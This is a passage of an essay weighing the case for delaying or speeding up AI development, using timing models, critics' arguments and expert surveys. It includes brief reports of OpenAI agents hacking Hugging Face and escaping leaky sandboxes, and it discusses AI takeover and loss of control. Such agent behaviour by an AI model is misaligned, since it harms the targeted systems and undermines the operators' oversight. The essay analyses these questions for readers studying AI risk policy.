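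That figure leaves out everything else that might destroy humanity during the wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) includes those dangers. Under this model, humanity should keep waiting as long as each year of delay raises the chance of surviving AI by a larger proportion than the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. Suppose that yearly chance is 0.1% and the risk from AI is 20%. Another year's delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by more than 0.001 × 0.8, or 0.08 percentage points.

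People now alive have more to lose by waiting. About 62 million die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose that superintelligence will either kill everyone, with probability p, or give very long lives to all who are still alive when it arrives. If developers launch it now, a typical person's chance of a very long life is 1 − p. If they wait a year and lower the risk by d, the chance becomes (1 − 0.0075) × (1 − p + d). The delay pays only if, approximately,

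d > 0.0075 × (1 − p)

| Risk now (p) | Cut needed from a year's delay | Share of the risk that this removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.74 points | 74% |
| 20% | 0.60 points | 3% |
| 50% | 0.38 points | 0.75% |
| 90% | 0.08 points | 0.08% |

For a year's delay to be worthwhile, safety researchers would have to remove three-quarters of the risk in that year if it is 1%, as Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope estimated, but less than a thousandth of it if it is 90%, as MIRI's leaders estimated. If the risk is below 0.75%, a year's delay isn't worthwhile even if it makes AI perfectly safe. People who agree about whose lives count can therefore reach opposite conclusions about delay solely because they estimate the risk differently.

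### Bostrom's surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes a fuller calculation for people now alive. He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering a dangerous operation. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom answers that everyone also dies if nobody does.

He assumes that the average person has 40 more years to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, which is about how long people would live on average if they kept the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds. If the only choices were to launch now or never, launching would lengthen the average life as long as (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, where p is the chance that launching kills everyone. This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%.

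Most risk advocates would accept superintelligence if it were built later, so his timing model is more useful. It assumes that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, and calculates how long to wait to give people the most years of life.

| Share of risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
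| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Some of these waits are probably much too short, even for someone who cares only about people now alive. An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, more than three times the present rate. At 2.5%, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts a 20% risk by about two percentage points. Removing 10% of the risk cuts it by almost exactly that much, so the model gives a wait of only eight months. With a death rate of 0.75%, the same formula gives about 11 years. The right wait is somewhat shorter, because people now alive will die at a faster rate as they age, but it is much closer to a decade than to eight months.

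The result also depends on other assumptions. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, the best wait grows from eight months to 2.6 years, because centuries of extra life count for less. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best wait falls to zero.

Bostrom also considers a pause after developers have built AGI but before they deploy it widely. He assumes safety work goes fastest then, because researchers can study the real system and use its help. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk nearly halves in the first 16 months after it arrives. If the risk starts at 20%, the best plan is to reach AGI as fast as possible and then pause for those 16 months. Bostrom's summary is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Accelerationists can cite his case for reaching AGI quickly, while risk advocates can cite his case for pausing before wide deployment.

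Critics objected that the calculation leaves out most of what people care about. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, Jan Kulveit wrote that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, makes a similar complaint and adds that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble. The model also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies like the certain death of 97% of people, though few would accept those certain deaths so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this standpoint all things considered, and that he was isolating one part of a complicated moral question. He also states in the paper that it doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

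It is unclear how much most people care about future generations. One reader was confident that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive stayed happy. Another cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked in the plainest way did not consider extinction uniquely bad.

Even people who have thought about the question for years disagree widely about how much risk reduction would justify a delay. Replying to Grace, Logan Riggs thought a year's delay would be worth it if it cut the risk by about one percentage point. Ryan Greenblatt would accept a year's delay for a cut of 0.002 percentage points if the only harm were the deaths in the meantime. A cut that small would prevent about 166,000 expected deaths among people now alive, while 62 million people would die during the wait, so the delay makes sense only if we give great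 weight to the long-run future.

### Jones on wealth and health

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for faster growth. He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. The expected loss is 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so people should use the AI. If the yearly risk is 2%, the loss is 12% and they should shut it down at once.

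As people grow richer, they have more to lose and need extra money less. If every doubling of consumption brings the same benefit, they should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit of extra consumption fades faster (a risk aversion of 2, in economists' terms), they should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%. On that assumption, even infinite wealth would make a year of life only a sixth more valuable than it is in America today.

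Jones's richer model replaces the yearly danger with a single risk of extinction at the start. With a risk aversion of 2, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for growth of 10% a year, and only 7.1% for immediate infinite consumption. But if AI brings 10% growth and also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 29%, because extra years of life don't lose value as quickly as extra consumption does. Abundance is therefore a weak reason to accept a large risk of extinction, and Marc Andreessen's argument about the deaths that AI could prevent is a much stronger one.

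Caring more about the future can make people in this model more willing to gamble. With very little discounting, a risk aversion of 2 and infinite consumption, the limit falls to 3.1% if AI doesn't affect health, but rises to 91% if it halves the death rate. The limit is so high in the second case because the model offers only two choices, using AI now or never, so rejecting it would deny longer lives to every later generation too. A ten-year delay would deprive far fewer people, and Jones acknowledges that waiting for AI to become safer might be better. Tom Houlden's 2024 extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, lets people pause. After correcting an error in his code, he found that pausing was best in some cases.

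### Does waiting make AI safer?

If delay doesn't lower the risk at all, the only sensible choices are to launch superintelligence immediately or never. In Bostrom's basic model, launching immediately is then the better choice even at a 95% risk, but not at 99%.

Matthew Barnett, who favours acceleration, put the chance that AI directly causes extinction within 30 years at about 4%. By the break-even rule, a year's pause would have to remove 18% of that risk to be worthwhile. In his reply to Grace, he doubted that it could, because he thinks safety research depends on using the technology in the real world and learning from what goes wrong.

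Greenblatt answered with a more specific proposal. Developers would stop making AI more capable at about the point when it could do all kinds of safety research, but people would go on using it. He thought two years of this would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a half or a third. At Barnett's risk level of 4%, the pause would gain 2 or 1.3 points and lose about 1.4, so the gains and losses would roughly balance. At a risk of 20%, it would gain at least 6.7 points and lose only 1.2. The proposal also answers much of Barnett's objection, since researchers could still learn from AI in use.

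A pause could increase the risk. If chips and algorithms keep improving while training stops, developers may make a sudden leap when the pause ends. For example, if a developer's effective computing power triples every year, its first model after a two-year pause could use nine times as much as its last, and nobody would have experience with the models in between. Bostrom adds that if a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse a later one that would have helped more. But these arguments are about how and when to pause, and a pause that also covered chips and algorithms would avoid much of the leap.

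### Can anyone slow it down?

Someone who thinks AI development is unstoppable may believe the risk is high and still race. Suppose a company thinks its own superintelligence would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a rival's would have a 25% chance. If the company stops, there is some chance, q, that everyone else stops too. The risk after stopping is (1 − q) × 25%, which is below 20% only if q is more than 20%. A company that puts the chance of a general halt below 20% will keep building, even if it would welcome a halt.

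The rival can reason the same way about the first company. Both companies then race, although each would prefer that neither did, and at least one is wrong about being the safer builder. This helps explain how people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction can also lead the companies building frontier AI. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei describes many ways AI could go terribly wrong but, according to Haggstrom, insists that pushing forward is the only option.

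Governments can reason the same way. In the discussion of Grace's essay, a reader called Knight Lee observed that some people who oppose slowing down believe in the danger but think things will go better if their own country builds superintelligence before an adversary does.

Bostrom thinks the least troublesome pause would be for the leading developer to use the time its lead gives it to take extra precautions. This needs no new law or treaty, and it ends when a competitor catches up. But today's leads last only a few months. Longer pauses would require agreement between rivals. He suggests that America and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

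That would be difficult, but the argument for racing holds only if it is close to impossible. In the example above, a 21% chance of a general halt was enough to make stopping the safer choice. People who are sure that nobody can stop AI are also less likely to try, which makes a halt less likely.

### Who would enforce a pause?

Some people accept that governments could stop AI but fear what enforcing a ban would turn those governments into. Yudkowsky and Soares want states to enforce a worldwide ban that covers AI systems, computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. Bostrom warns that tight global enforcement could lead towards totalitarianism, and that a temporary ban could become permanent because there would be nowhere left to develop AI. A looser ban with an exemption for national security might push AI development into the military, where there is less public oversight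 and a greater risk that someone uses AI to seize power.

Suppose a pause would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 20% to 15% but had a 3% chance of producing a permanent world tyranny. Even someone who considered that tyranny as bad as extinction should accept the pause, but they should refuse it if the chance of tyranny were 8%.

However, a race could also end in tyranny if the first country or company to control a superintelligence could overpower everyone else, and there would be less time to set up checks on its power. Fear of tyranny is therefore a reason to move fast only for people who, like Guillaume Verdon, expect many competing AIs and no single winner.

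### Changing one assumption at a time

The first row of the table describes a risk advocate who counts the interests of everyone who might ever live, puts the risk from AI at 20%, and thinks a year's delay would remove a fiftieth of that risk. In this row, other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. Each later row changes one of these assumptions and keeps the rest. Gains and losses are percentage-point changes in the chance of a good future or, in rows that count only people alive now, in the chance of a very long life.

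| Assumption changed | Gain from a year's delay | Loss from a year's delay | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.08 | Delay |
| Only people now alive count | 0.40 | 0.60 | Speed |
| The risk from AI is 3% | 0.06 | 0.10 | Speed |
| A year's delay removes only a five-hundredth of the risk | 0.04 | 0.08 | Speed |
| There is a 50% chance that rivals carry on and build an AI with a 21% risk | 0.20 | 0.54 | Speed |
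| Enforcing the delay has a 1% chance of causing a permanent tyranny as bad as extinction | 0.40 | 0.88 | Speed |
| AIs that took over would create as much value as humanity | 0 | 0.10 | Speed |

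## Which supporters of fast AI development reject the superintelligence premises?

Many people who want AI built quickly don't expect superintelligence, or don't expect it soon. Yglesias thought in 2024 that the vast majority of people who argue against the "doomers" are superintelligence sceptics. He calls them normalizers, because they have the same sorts of opinion about AI as about cryptocurrency or social media. Some are excited about making money from start-ups and others think that pessimism about technology holds society back, views that don't require any opinion about machines smarter than people.

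These supporters argue that if AI is a very useful technology with ordinary risks, delay loses a lot and gains little. If only people now alive count, anyone who puts the risk of extinction below the previous section's 0.75% threshold should reject even a year's delay. The best-known sceptics differ in why they think the risk is low, and events in 2026 weakened some of their reasons more than others.

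### Andreessen's toaster

Marc Andreessen denies that AI has aims. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he describes it as mathematics and code that people own and control, like any other technology. He argues that animals and humans want things because their ancestors competed to survive over billions of years of evolution, and AI has no such history. Fortune (2023) quotes his conclusion that AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals" and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He added that AI may be the most powerful technology anyone has invented but is still a "technical development" that responds to prompts.

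He is right that human wants came from evolution, but evolution may not be the only source of wants, because training also selects for behaviour. A developer who rewards a network for finishing tasks gets one that behaves as if it wants to finish them. Other people have to deal with that behaviour whether or not the network feels anything.

In June 2026 Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AGI had arrived about three months earlier (Hale, 2026, *"We crossed that about 3 months ago"*). That was premature by the usual definition, since METR's staff found in November that models still couldn't design an evaluation worth using. Saying that AGI has arrived also makes his 2023 claim harder to defend, because the claim must now be true of a machine he considers as capable as a person.

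"Responds to prompts" described a 2023 chatbot fairly, because it gave one answer and stopped. An agent may now work for days on one prompt. If it acts every ten seconds for two days, it takes 17,280 actions, and checking each one for ten seconds would take a person six eight-hour working days. In practice, people set the goal and look at the result, much as they would with an employee.

"Tool" still makes sense as a legal description. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held OpenAI's management responsible when the company's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and few people would want to blame the agents. But calling such a system a tool is a poor way to predict what it will do. OpenAI lost control of those agents even though it owned them the whole time.

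Andreessen also asks risk advocates some fair questions in the version of *Why AI Will Save the World* on Andreessen Horowitz's website. He asks what their testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know we were entering a danger zone. He complains that they mostly don't answer, and calls their position "a conspiracy theory about math and code".

They can now answer part of his complaint. Steve Omohundro predicted in 2008 that systems with harmless goals would seek resources and access that nobody intended them to have, and OpenAI's agents did so in 2026. Anthropic's safety policy sets a measurable threshold for automated research. But his complaint still applies to the claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone, because nobody can safely test it.

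### LeCun and the limits of language

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks. In April 2023 he argued publicly against the proposed six-month pause. He expects machines to match people eventually but doesn't think language models will.

In 2023 he gave a mathematical reason. Suppose that each token a model writes has a chance e of taking the answer somewhere it can't recover from. If these errors are independent, the chance that an answer of n tokens is right is

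(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 0.1% per token, a 1,000-token answer would be right 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer would be right about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this without redesigning the models.

Later developments have weakened that argument. Models now reason at far greater length, and in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. The formula assumes that no mistake can be undone, but a model can notice an error and go back.

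LeCun's more recent objection is about the physical world. In Seoul in October 2026, he granted that language models do well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but said that most information about the real world is much harder to predict (IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆*, 2026). He added that a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. He wants "world models", which would learn physical laws and causes and predict the results of an action. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he left Meta to build them at his own company, AMI Labs.

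He had said in January 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. GPT-4 could answer such questions a year later. Driving is a better example of a real gap, because a system has to act in the world as well as describe it.

But this gap is only somewhat reassuring, because an AI doesn't need to drive to do AI research or break into a computer network. LeCun's company is also trying to build the kind of machine he thinks could reach human level, so his doubts about language models would no longer be reassuring if it succeeded. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2024 that AGI would arrive gradually and that being intelligent doesn't make a system want to dominate. He expects engineers to build in the goals and guardrails.

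In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun says he has "zero concerns" about the agents that hacked Hugging Face. He argues that "those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that OpenAI's sandboxes, which should have contained them, were leaky and badly designed.

Risk advocates could accept nearly all of that. Omohundro's chess robot also does what its makers asked when it breaks into other people's computers. Better sandboxes would surely help, and LeCun may be right that the incident was "totally preventable". But he also thinks that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, which weakens his case for having no concerns about what they build.

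### Not soon, and not suddenly

David Sacks, an investor who became the White House's chief adviser on AI in 2025, rejected the idea of a runaway takeoff. Two days after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, he wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that doomers had predicted one model would improve itself and leave the others behind, but the leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking one another. He welcomed this because no single company held all the power. He also thought that models still needed people to set their objectives and check their work, and that predictions of mass job losses were "as overhyped as AGI itself". He acknowledged that the race could change.

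The similar scores were weaker evidence than he supposed. A leader's advantage grows by itself only once AI does most of the research and the returns to research are high. In August 2025 people still did most of the research, so anyone who expected an intelligence explosion later would also have expected similar scores then.

Sacks has so far been right to doubt that there would be a single winner. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, separately found weaknesses in cryptography at about the same time. His doubts about self-improvement look weaker, because METR thinks Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October 2026, mostly because of AI.

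Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further that month, calling the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". One disappointing release could not prove that, and six months later Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon roughly five times as long as GPT-5's.

Forecasts have since moved the other way. Mowshowitz thinks it is clearly a mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 no meaningful chance. He puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research that year somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting to METR's findings. He also reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. These forecasts may all be wrong, but GPT-5 is no longer a good enough reason for a government to plan on AGI being far away.

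By October 2026 Sacks was also making a different argument. After Bill Gates warned that AI could kill a billion people, Sacks replied by questioning whether any regulation could work, according to *Silicon Valley Investor David Sacks Torched Bill Gates* (Terzo, 2026). A person could ask that question and still agree with Gates about the danger.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, accepts some of the superintelligence premises but rejects predictions of catastrophe. In March 2024 he said that AI might pass any human test within five years. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*, reports that he sees a "0% chance" of AI ending the world by 2030 and prefers governing AI with existing laws rather than new ones.

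Huang's claim only covers the period up to 2030. Hinton's 10% chance of extinction over 20 years, spread evenly, comes to less than 2% by the start of 2030. Even if Hinton is right, the world will very probably still exist then, and Huang will seem to have been right.

Huang is also less dismissive of loss of control than of extinction. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Huang praised his courage and advised any AI company that feels it has lost control to slow down or pause (Scribner, 2026, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*). Nvidia is working to prevent more breaches by AI agents (Hong, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*).

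He suspects the industry's pessimists of having "ulterior reasons", a phrase in the title of another article by Hong (2026), *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. Both he and the pessimists may have such reasons. Dario Amodei proposed a slowdown on September 12, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it. When markets next opened, Nvidia's shares fell 3.4%. We can't tell from either side's financial interests whether its forecast is right.

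### Trump's "hoax"

On September 14, 2026, President Trump telephoned Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles and put him on speakerphone. Trump said that robots and AI would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax". He suggested that political opponents or China might be behind the push to slow down, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). He also called data centres the oil of the next 20 to 25 years and "bigger than the internet".

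"Hoax" implies that the people giving the warnings don't believe them. But Coxon gave up his job over his warnings, and Amodei, Altman and Musk asked for limits on their own business. They could be mistaken, but people trying to deceive others for profit would be unlikely to do these things.

In early November, Trump said that AI's risks were manageable and that he didn't mind guardrails, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). He was even willing to work with Democrats on guardrails, as long as the guardrails didn't make America fall behind, according to 财联社's *AI安全之争持续发酵，特朗普再谈AI* (2026).

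Trump's description of the danger changed from day to day, but he opposed a slowdown throughout. The day before the "hoax" call, he opposed a slowdown but not all guardrails, as Duster (2026) reported in *Trump warns against slowing down AI*. Hours later, he called himself a sufficient guardrail, according to the Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). According to 财联社, the investor Michael Burry believes Trump opposes a slowdown because AI construction is holding up the American economy and he can't let it stop.

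Some of Trump's allies are equally scornful but more cautious. In an essay that Welborn (2026) excerpts in *Super Intelligence Doomers Want to Control a Monster That Doesn’t Exist*, the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel calls the fear of rogue AI unproven theory. But he accepts that AI is incredibly powerful and that people must test it, monitor it, and sometimes restrict it if engineers aren't confident in their controls. Many risk advocates would support these measures as a first step.

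### Mechanize and the automation of everything

The founders of Mechanize reject much less of the case for superintelligence than the others do. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil started the company in April 2025 to automate all work, and pointed out that the world's workers earn more than $60 trillion a year. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces where AI companies can train their models, starting with software engineering.

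They doubt that a software-only intelligence explosion will happen. In March 2025 Erdil and Barnett argued that most of AI's value would come from automating ordinary jobs, because formal research accounts for only a small part of productivity growth. They also thought that an AI that could do all of a researcher's work would need skills that could automate most other jobs too. If so, the wider economy should visibly change before or alongside AI research. Besiroglu and Erdil also stress the shortage of computing power for experiments.

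Their alternative could still transform the economy. In a 2023 paper, Erdil and Besiroglu considered it plausible, though far from certain, that AI able to replace most human labour would make the economy grow by 30% a year. At that rate, output would be almost 14 times as large after a decade, compared with 1.3 times at today's 3%. Andreessen and Mechanize's founders both want fast AI development, but their views on employment are incompatible. Andreessen wrote in 2023 that technology doesn't destroy jobs "and never will" (Fortune, 2023).

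Erdil has come to expect advanced AI much sooner. In April 2025 his median date for AI that could do any remote job was about 2045, which implies about a 7% chance in any two-year period if the yearly chance is constant. By November 2026 he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, even though that is a more demanding event than AI being able to do any remote job.

The argument about visible, economy-wide change has also weakened. METR's estimate implies that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic well before it had automated most other work. That doesn't establish a software-only explosion, but Mechanize's products help models write software, a skill such an explosion would need.

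### Can the benefits be huge and the dangers small?

Andreessen wrote in 2023 that AI was on a par with electricity and microchips, and probably beyond them. Someone can consistently expect this much good from a technology and little harm, because we can't infer the size of its worst accident from the size of its benefits. Electricity changed almost every home and workplace, but its accidents mostly stay local. Nuclear weapons could destroy whole countries, though they have had few everyday uses.

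The best reply to risk advocates is that many limited systems under human direction can bring large benefits. AlphaFold, an AI from Google DeepMind, had predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins by 2022, and two of its creators later shared a Nobel Prize, but it can't make a plan or send an email. If a thousand systems this narrow each did 0.05% of the world's work, together they would do half of it, and none could plan a takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor, who criticize both camps, also want people to limit what AI systems can do. Steven Pinker's view of intelligence as a collection of separate mechanisms is consistent with this approach too.

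But AI companies are mostly not selling limited systems. If an agent does 95% of a job instantly and a person does the rest, output can rise at most 20-fold. A competitor that removes the person avoids that cap, so systems will stay limited only if laws, insurers or cautious customers require it. In a 2023 essay, however, Andreessen asked governments to let companies build AI as fast and aggressively as they can.

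A person can, without contradiction, promise that AI will be more transformative than electricity and deny that it will be comparably dangerous, as long as the promise is about limited systems. That position is much harder to hold consistently for someone who promises agents that replace whole workforces, because an agent that can run a company unsupervised can also do a great deal of damage.

The table covers three of the superintelligence premises, plus whether AI could have its own aims. It leaves out the cosmic future, which most of these people seldom discuss. A person can hold some of these beliefs and reject others. Andreessen, for example, calls intelligence the engine of progress but denies that an intelligent machine wants anything. A dash means the person took no clear position in the statements above.

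| Who | AGI from scaling | Intelligence explosion | Power from intelligence | AI with its own aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Says AGI has already arrived | Yes, driven by markets | Yes, for whoever owns the machines | No |
| Yann LeCun | Not from language models | Not a sudden one | — | Only goals that engineers build in |
| David Sacks (2025) | Overhyped | No sign of one | Yes, if one company had a monopoly | Not so far |
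| Sriram Krishnan (2025) | Not soon | — | — | — |
| Jensen Huang | Soon, if passing human tests is enough | — | — | — |
| Mechanize's founders | Expect AI to do all work eventually | Not from software alone | Gradually, through the economy | Yes, according to Barnett |
| Donald Trump | — | — | Yes, between countries | Says AI won't take over |

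## How widely are the premises held, and how have the forecasts fared?

Most of the views compared so far come from the books, manifestos and interviews of well-known people, and these sources don't show how common the views are. Surveys cover far more people, but nearly all are of AI researchers or forecasters, many of whom belong to neither camp.

### When, how fast and how dangerous

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the best-known survey. In the autumn of 2023 it contacted researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060.

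Other respondents forecast that machines would be able to take over every occupation by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so this date should be close to the 2047 forecast for human-level AI. Answers also varied with the form of the question. Researchers who named the year by which they expected even odds of human-level AI put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed dates implied 34 years. The 2047 figure combines both sets of answers, so it is a poor guide to any particular decade.

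Typical expert forecasts have stayed near the middle of the century for more than ten years. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an earlier poll in which the odds reached 50% between 2040 and 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers April and May, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happened, expected it in 2050. Together these imply about a 40% chance by 2050. The experts answered before METR's findings at Anthropic and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but even then the AI Futures Project expected AGI much sooner.

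Grace and colleagues asked researchers about the argument for an intelligence explosion, that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median researcher thought the argument about as likely to be right as wrong, as in 2016 and 2022. The median estimate of the chance of explosive progress was 20% within two years of human-level AI and 80% within 30 years. The typical researcher thus found something like the weak form of the second premise plausible and gave the strong form a modest chance.

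The median researcher also gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The mean was 16% because a minority gave very high figures. A separate group gave a median of 10% for the chance of the same outcome through people's inability to control AI. If both groups think alike, this second median should not be higher than the first, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take part. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thought the questions promoted the idea of an existential threat.

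The choice of respondents affects the results even more than the wording of the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard, asked nearly the same question before the discussion began, gave a median answer between 40% and 60%. People who attend an event about AI risk are probably more worried about it than most. Language models' estimates vary far less than people's. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), 241 models gave a median of 10%, and nine-tenths of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. But the models were trained on much the same text, so their estimates are far from independent.

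### Tools or agents

Researchers have been more doubtful about scaling than about AGI itself. In March 2025 an AAAI panel published a survey with 475 respondents, most of them academics. It found that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) got a similar result from 111 experts. Only 27% agreed that existing methods could produce AGI, which he defined strictly as AI better at science than the best human scientists. On a five-point scale of agreement, safety researchers averaged 3.6 and academics 2.4. This suggests much stronger support for the first premise among safety researchers, but the sample included only about ten of them, most from a single fellowship. Both surveys predate the long-running agents and mathematical proofs of 2026, and opinion may have changed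 considerably since.

Field found that his experts' answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a badly behaved one, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. The other group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Andreessen's toaster and Omohundro's chess robot illustrate the two views.

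Field suspects that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the arguments. Of those he surveyed, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and people who knew the idea better were less likely to think the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

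Researchers at AI companies and universities tend to disagree about the second premise. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could keep improving itself. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

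Company researchers told the interviewers that they had seen earlier objections fail themselves. But believers also tend to join these companies, which can raise more money if investors have high expectations. Academics have the opposite incentive, and one said that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The 25 interviewees weren't typical even of AI researchers. Another 157 people didn't accept the invitation, and the interviewers had found seven of the 25 by searching for phrases such as "intelligence explosion".

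In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI will improve faster than people can understand or control it. The petition doesn't show how many of their colleagues disagreed, but the worry is no longer limited to a few people inside the companies.

A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Existential threats weren't the main answer, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Researchers may still take the risk seriously, since someone who gives extinction a 5% chance could easily say that fraud or unemployment worries them more.

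### Nobody has counted the accelerationists

None of these surveys identifies accelerationists as a group. The nearest substitute is a question from 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked researchers what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Of those asked, 15.6% chose much faster progress, 22.8% somewhat faster, and about 35% slower. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That suggests a shift towards caution, but the two surveys asked different questions.

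Wanting AGI sooner is a poor sign of belief in superintelligence. In Field's survey, people who wanted it sooner tended to see AI as a tool, which is closer to Yann LeCun's view than to Nick Land's. If the same is true of people outside research, Yglesias was right that most opponents of the "doomers" are superintelligence sceptics.

Nobody knows how many people with "e/acc" in their online profiles have read or accept Verdon's ideas about thermodynamics. Claims about what accelerationists believe can therefore safely cover only the writers who have set out their views.

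### The olympiad forecast

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various dangers to humanity, and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the first forecasts with what happened. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. An AI achieved that score in July 2025.

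The two groups also forecast how well AI would do on three benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The experts gave the actual results chances of 21% to 44%, and the superforecasters gave them 7% to 20%. If we treat the olympiad and the three benchmarks as independent tests, the results favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But all four results were surprising for much the same reason, that language models improved so fast, so the true ratio is probably closer to the olympiad's 3.7 to 1. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025, most of which were on other subjects.

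Two well-known risk advocates had estimated the chance of the same olympiad result a few months earlier. Paul Christiano gave gold by 2025 about an 8% chance, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Yudkowsky's forecast was more accurate, but he too thought gold was unlikely.

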